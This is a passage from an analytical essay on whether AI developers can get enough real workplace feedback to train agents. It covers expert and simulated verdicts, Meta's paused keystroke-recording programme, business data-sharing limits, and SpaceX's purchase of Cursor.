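A developer that is short of actuaries can pay some. If each verdict takes two hours at $100 an hour, 6,250 verdicts would cost $1.25 million, which a large developer could easily afford for one update. One update for each of a thousand occupations would cost $1.25 billion, still a small part of the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026. But if each update needed 100,000 verdicts, the total would be $20 billion. Paid experts can therefore replace users only if a modest number of careful verdicts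 is enough.

Simulated users cost less than real ones. Jackson and colleagues call the research on them promising but say that simulation unavoidably introduces error, because a model of a person will differ from the person. A developer can measure some of that error with a fairly small sample of real users. If half of real customers approve of an agent's work, 2,500 verdicts are enough to estimate the approval rate with a standard error of one percentage point. A company with few users could therefore check whether its simulator is right on average. It would need far more verdicts to check whether the simulator is also right about each small group of users, such as actuaries who work for small insurers.

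Automatic graders are also spreading beyond code. To train Grok 4.5, Cursor had engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, then had large groups of agents build, test and refine the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and that the training covered other office work as well as software. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor describes a longer training run on harder tasks that take several hours. At least one company with an enormous supply of user data is therefore still investing heavily in long simulated tasks. But people still have to decide how to verify each solution, which is the hard part when only the client knows what a good result is.

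Better sample efficiency would weaken the constraint most. If a model needed 100 verdicts to learn an actuary's preferences instead of 100,000, even a company with 100 actuaries could collect them in a day, and having more users than that would hardly matter. Developers would still need contact with real work, as Reed argues, but nearly all of them could get enough of it.

### Whether recording people at work would be enough

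Davidson's Forethought essay suggests a way for AI to get experience of real jobs without data from customers. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would give AI 300 years' worth of experience within four months.

The arithmetic is right. A thousand people working for four months would do 4,000 months of work, or about 333 years. Four months have about 87 working days, so the recordings would cover about 87,000 days of work in each job. Paying the volunteers an extra $10 an hour would cost about $7 million per job, or about $7 billion for a thousand jobs. That is roughly what DePue thinks developers already pay data vendors in a year.

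The 300 years of recordings would cover rare events well. Something that happens to an accountant once in ten years would appear about 33 times. But the recordings would be made in parallel rather than consecutively, so none would follow a decision for more than four months, and they would miss processes that take longer. Recordings made from May to August would also miss the year-end accounts at most companies.

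Recordings also show how people do a task but don't evaluate a model's own attempts at it. They show what the accountant did with an invoice but not always why. A reader of DePue's essay who talks to companies adopting Claude comments that these companies "can hardly describe their workflows". Davidson expects that a far more efficient learner could work out much of this, as human trainees do, but accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer. To learn those, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

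On 21 April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would collect AI training data from their computers. It was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work applications, and to take occasional pictures of their screens. Geo News' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports this from memos seen by Reuters. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as how they navigate drop-down menus.

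Employees objected, and by early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition. Meta had by then begun letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month, the company paused the programme because sensitive data had been left exposed, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended after the protests and an internal leak of the collected information.

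Nine weeks passed between the announcement and the pause. If Meta had recorded 2,000 people throughout, it would have collected about 345 years of work, spread over many jobs. Meta's difficulty was evidently with consent and security rather than volume, even though an employer has more power over its own staff than an AI developer has over strangers. One badly run programme doesn't show that well-paid volunteers would refuse, but it does suggest that four months is optimistic for recording a thousand occupations at once.

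### Why businesses refuse to share

The most valuable records of office work belong to businesses, and AI developers commonly promise not to train on them. Davidson says the winning pitch to business customers today is "we will never train on your data". A company may owe its profits to what its staff know about pricing or suppliers, and if a general model learns this, competitors can use it too.

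The AI developer might also become a competitor. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn that a developer could learn a customer's business from its prompts and files, then sell a rival service. They consider software, law and finance especially exposed, because employees there enter so much of the product itself into the model. They say it is unclear whether any developer is doing this.

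Some owners may be waiting for a better price. Another reader of DePue's essay claims that many publishers who licensed their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value the data more today. The reader names no publishers, but if data is becoming scarcer, owners do have a reason to sell later, and their waiting reduces the supply further.

Davidson thinks a high enough price would overcome most refusals. A model trained on a company's data could be useful across the whole economy, so the developer could offer more than the company expected to earn from keeping the data private, perhaps paying in its own shares. Competition among the owners should also help the developer. If ten insurers have similar records, the developer needs only a few to sell, and the others' records then lose much of their value. A company with unique records can hold out longer.

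Davidson also proposes training a separate model for each customer that only that customer can use. The customer keeps its advantage, though part of it is now held in the model. Jackson and colleagues are already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and say live training suits this well because it can learn from one group of users. One of DePue's readers would go further and have the model learn on the customer's own premises, sending nothing back to the developer.

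These arrangements reduce the shortage for the customer more than for the developer. If ten firms each have 30 years of recorded work, ten separate models learn from 30 years each, while one shared model could learn from 300. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower with separate models. The developer's general model would learn nothing from these customers, so companies without such a deal wouldn't benefit.

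### What contracts and the law prevent

The main barrier is contractual. Dinneen and Vagle quote OpenAI's business terms, which bar it from using customers' content to develop or improve its services without their explicit agreement, and Anthropic's, under which it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Both definitions of customer content cover inputs and outputs, but it is unclear whether they cover summaries or usage patterns that a developer derives from them. Anthropic's wording also doesn't clearly rule out using customers' work to write a private benchmark, which could guide training without any of the original files entering the training set.

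Customers would also struggle to detect a breach, since only the developer knows what data its models were trained on. Developers currently have to store customers' data until the next training run, but a model that learned continually could update its weights during use and keep no records, which could make a breach even harder to detect.

Other areas of US law add limited protection. To win a trade-secret case, a company has to identify a specific secret that it took reasonable steps to protect. Much of what an AI developer could learn is general know-how spread over millions of prompts, which is hard to identify as a specific secret. Even if the company won, a court would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a whole model. Federal antitrust law mainly protects competition between rivals, so it generally wouldn't stop a dominant developer from demanding data as a condition of access.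 European law can treat such a demand as an abuse of dominance, but Dinneen and Vagle think cases take too long to help.

The restrictions therefore depend heavily on bargaining power. While several developers offer similar models, a business can leave any that insists on training on its work. If one model were far ahead, its developer could ask for much more. Dinneen and Vagle see an early sign of this in Anthropic's decision not to offer its Fable 5 model to organisations that allow no data retention. Anthropic says it keeps the data for safety work and does not train on it, so the example shows only that customers will accept new conditions for a leading model.

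A business willing to share its data may hold information about people who haven't agreed to share it, such as patients or a law firm's clients. Davidson doubts that legal barriers of this kind would cause a long delay, and expects competition to reduce resistance in general. Once one company in an industry gains a large advantage from AI trained on its work, the others may have to follow to stay competitive. This seems likely in software or retail, but less so in hospitals and government offices, which face less competition.

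### Buying access to people at work

Since business records are hard to get, a developer may prefer to buy a product that people already use for work. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In April, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power in return for help with its models and an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had dropped the option, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX completed the purchase in August, according to both Cursor and Moon (2026) in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

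SpaceX told investors that it expected Cursor's records of prompts, revisions and design decisions to improve its Grok models. SpaceX already had access to about 350 million posts a day on X, but posts rarely show someone doing a job and finding out whether the result works. It also wanted Cursor's customers and the demand they would create for its data centres, so the $60 billion price for Cursor covers more than the data.

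The same filing describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. So SpaceX had enough computing power to rent some out but few records of programmers at work, while Cursor had those records and wanted more computing power. SpaceX's deal with Cursor suggests that usage data is worth most to a company that already has plenty of computing power.

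It is too early to say whether the data was worth buying. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which was trained partly on Cursor's data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in SpaceXAI's own comparisons, but SpaceXAI did not claim that it beat rivals' largest and latest models. Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally entered the training set, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on Cursor's private benchmark.

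Some investors expect the benefit of user data to grow over time. The newsletter MBI Deep Dives quotes an argument from the ICML machine-learning conference that Claude Code leads in coding because its many users supply data that attracts more users, and that Cursor's data could help Grok overtake OpenAI's Codex. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic's coding product had been a great success for less than a year. The argument is plausible, but a better model would attract more programmers even if nobody trained on their sessions.

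Other deals give developers access to paid workers instead of users. Meta, for example, holds a 49% stake in the data-labelling company Scale AI, which connects it to people who can write tasks and grade answers on request. So far, developers are investing both in such companies and in products that many people use for work. If customers' judgments were already irreplaceable, we would expect developers to put less money into the labelling companies and more into those products.

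### Signs that the constraint is tightening

The clearest sign would be a quality gap that follows user share within an occupation. Comparisons between whole companies mix up user data with compute and staff, but comparing two occupations avoids much of this problem. Suppose developer A has most of the accountants and developer B most of the lawyers. Independent accountants and lawyers grade both models on new work each year:

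| | A, accounting | B, accounting | A, law | B, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 55% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Second year | 65% | 55% | 55% | 65% |

Each developer leads in the field where it has more users, and both leads have doubled from 5 points to 10. A general advantage in compute or talent would help a developer in both fields, so it couldn't explain this pattern. But each developer might have bought more tasks for its strongest field, so a fair test would also have to compare their spending on environments.

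Quality also attracts users, so it matters whether quality or the number of users changed first. The best evidence would come from a developer that lost users for a reason unrelated to quality. A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, could have provided such a case. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to withdraw its models from Cursor in November because it didn't trust Musk's companies to honour their contracts. OpenAI later dropped the plan, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. If OpenAI had gone ahead and many programmers had left Cursor, Cursor's models would have lost feedback for a reason unrelated to their quality.

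Prices would be another sign of scarcity. Suppose a business pays $1,000 a month for an agent, and someone there judges the 20 tasks it completes each month. A 30% discount in return for permission to train on that work would cost the developer $15 per verdict. Giving the service away would cost $50 per verdict in lost revenue, compared with $200 for a verdict from the expert who needs two hours. Developers could therefore afford very large discounts if user verdicts became scarce. They might instead drop the promise not to train on business data, or offer their best models only to customers who waive that promise.

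Developers could also test for the constraint by training one copy of each new model with user data and one without, then comparing them on work that real clients judge. If the gap between the copies grew from one generation to the next, user data would be becoming harder to replace. The same would be true if the gap grew between how much simulated users and real users approved of an agent's work. The constraint would be loosening if a new developer with hardly any users kept matching the leaders on work that clients judge.
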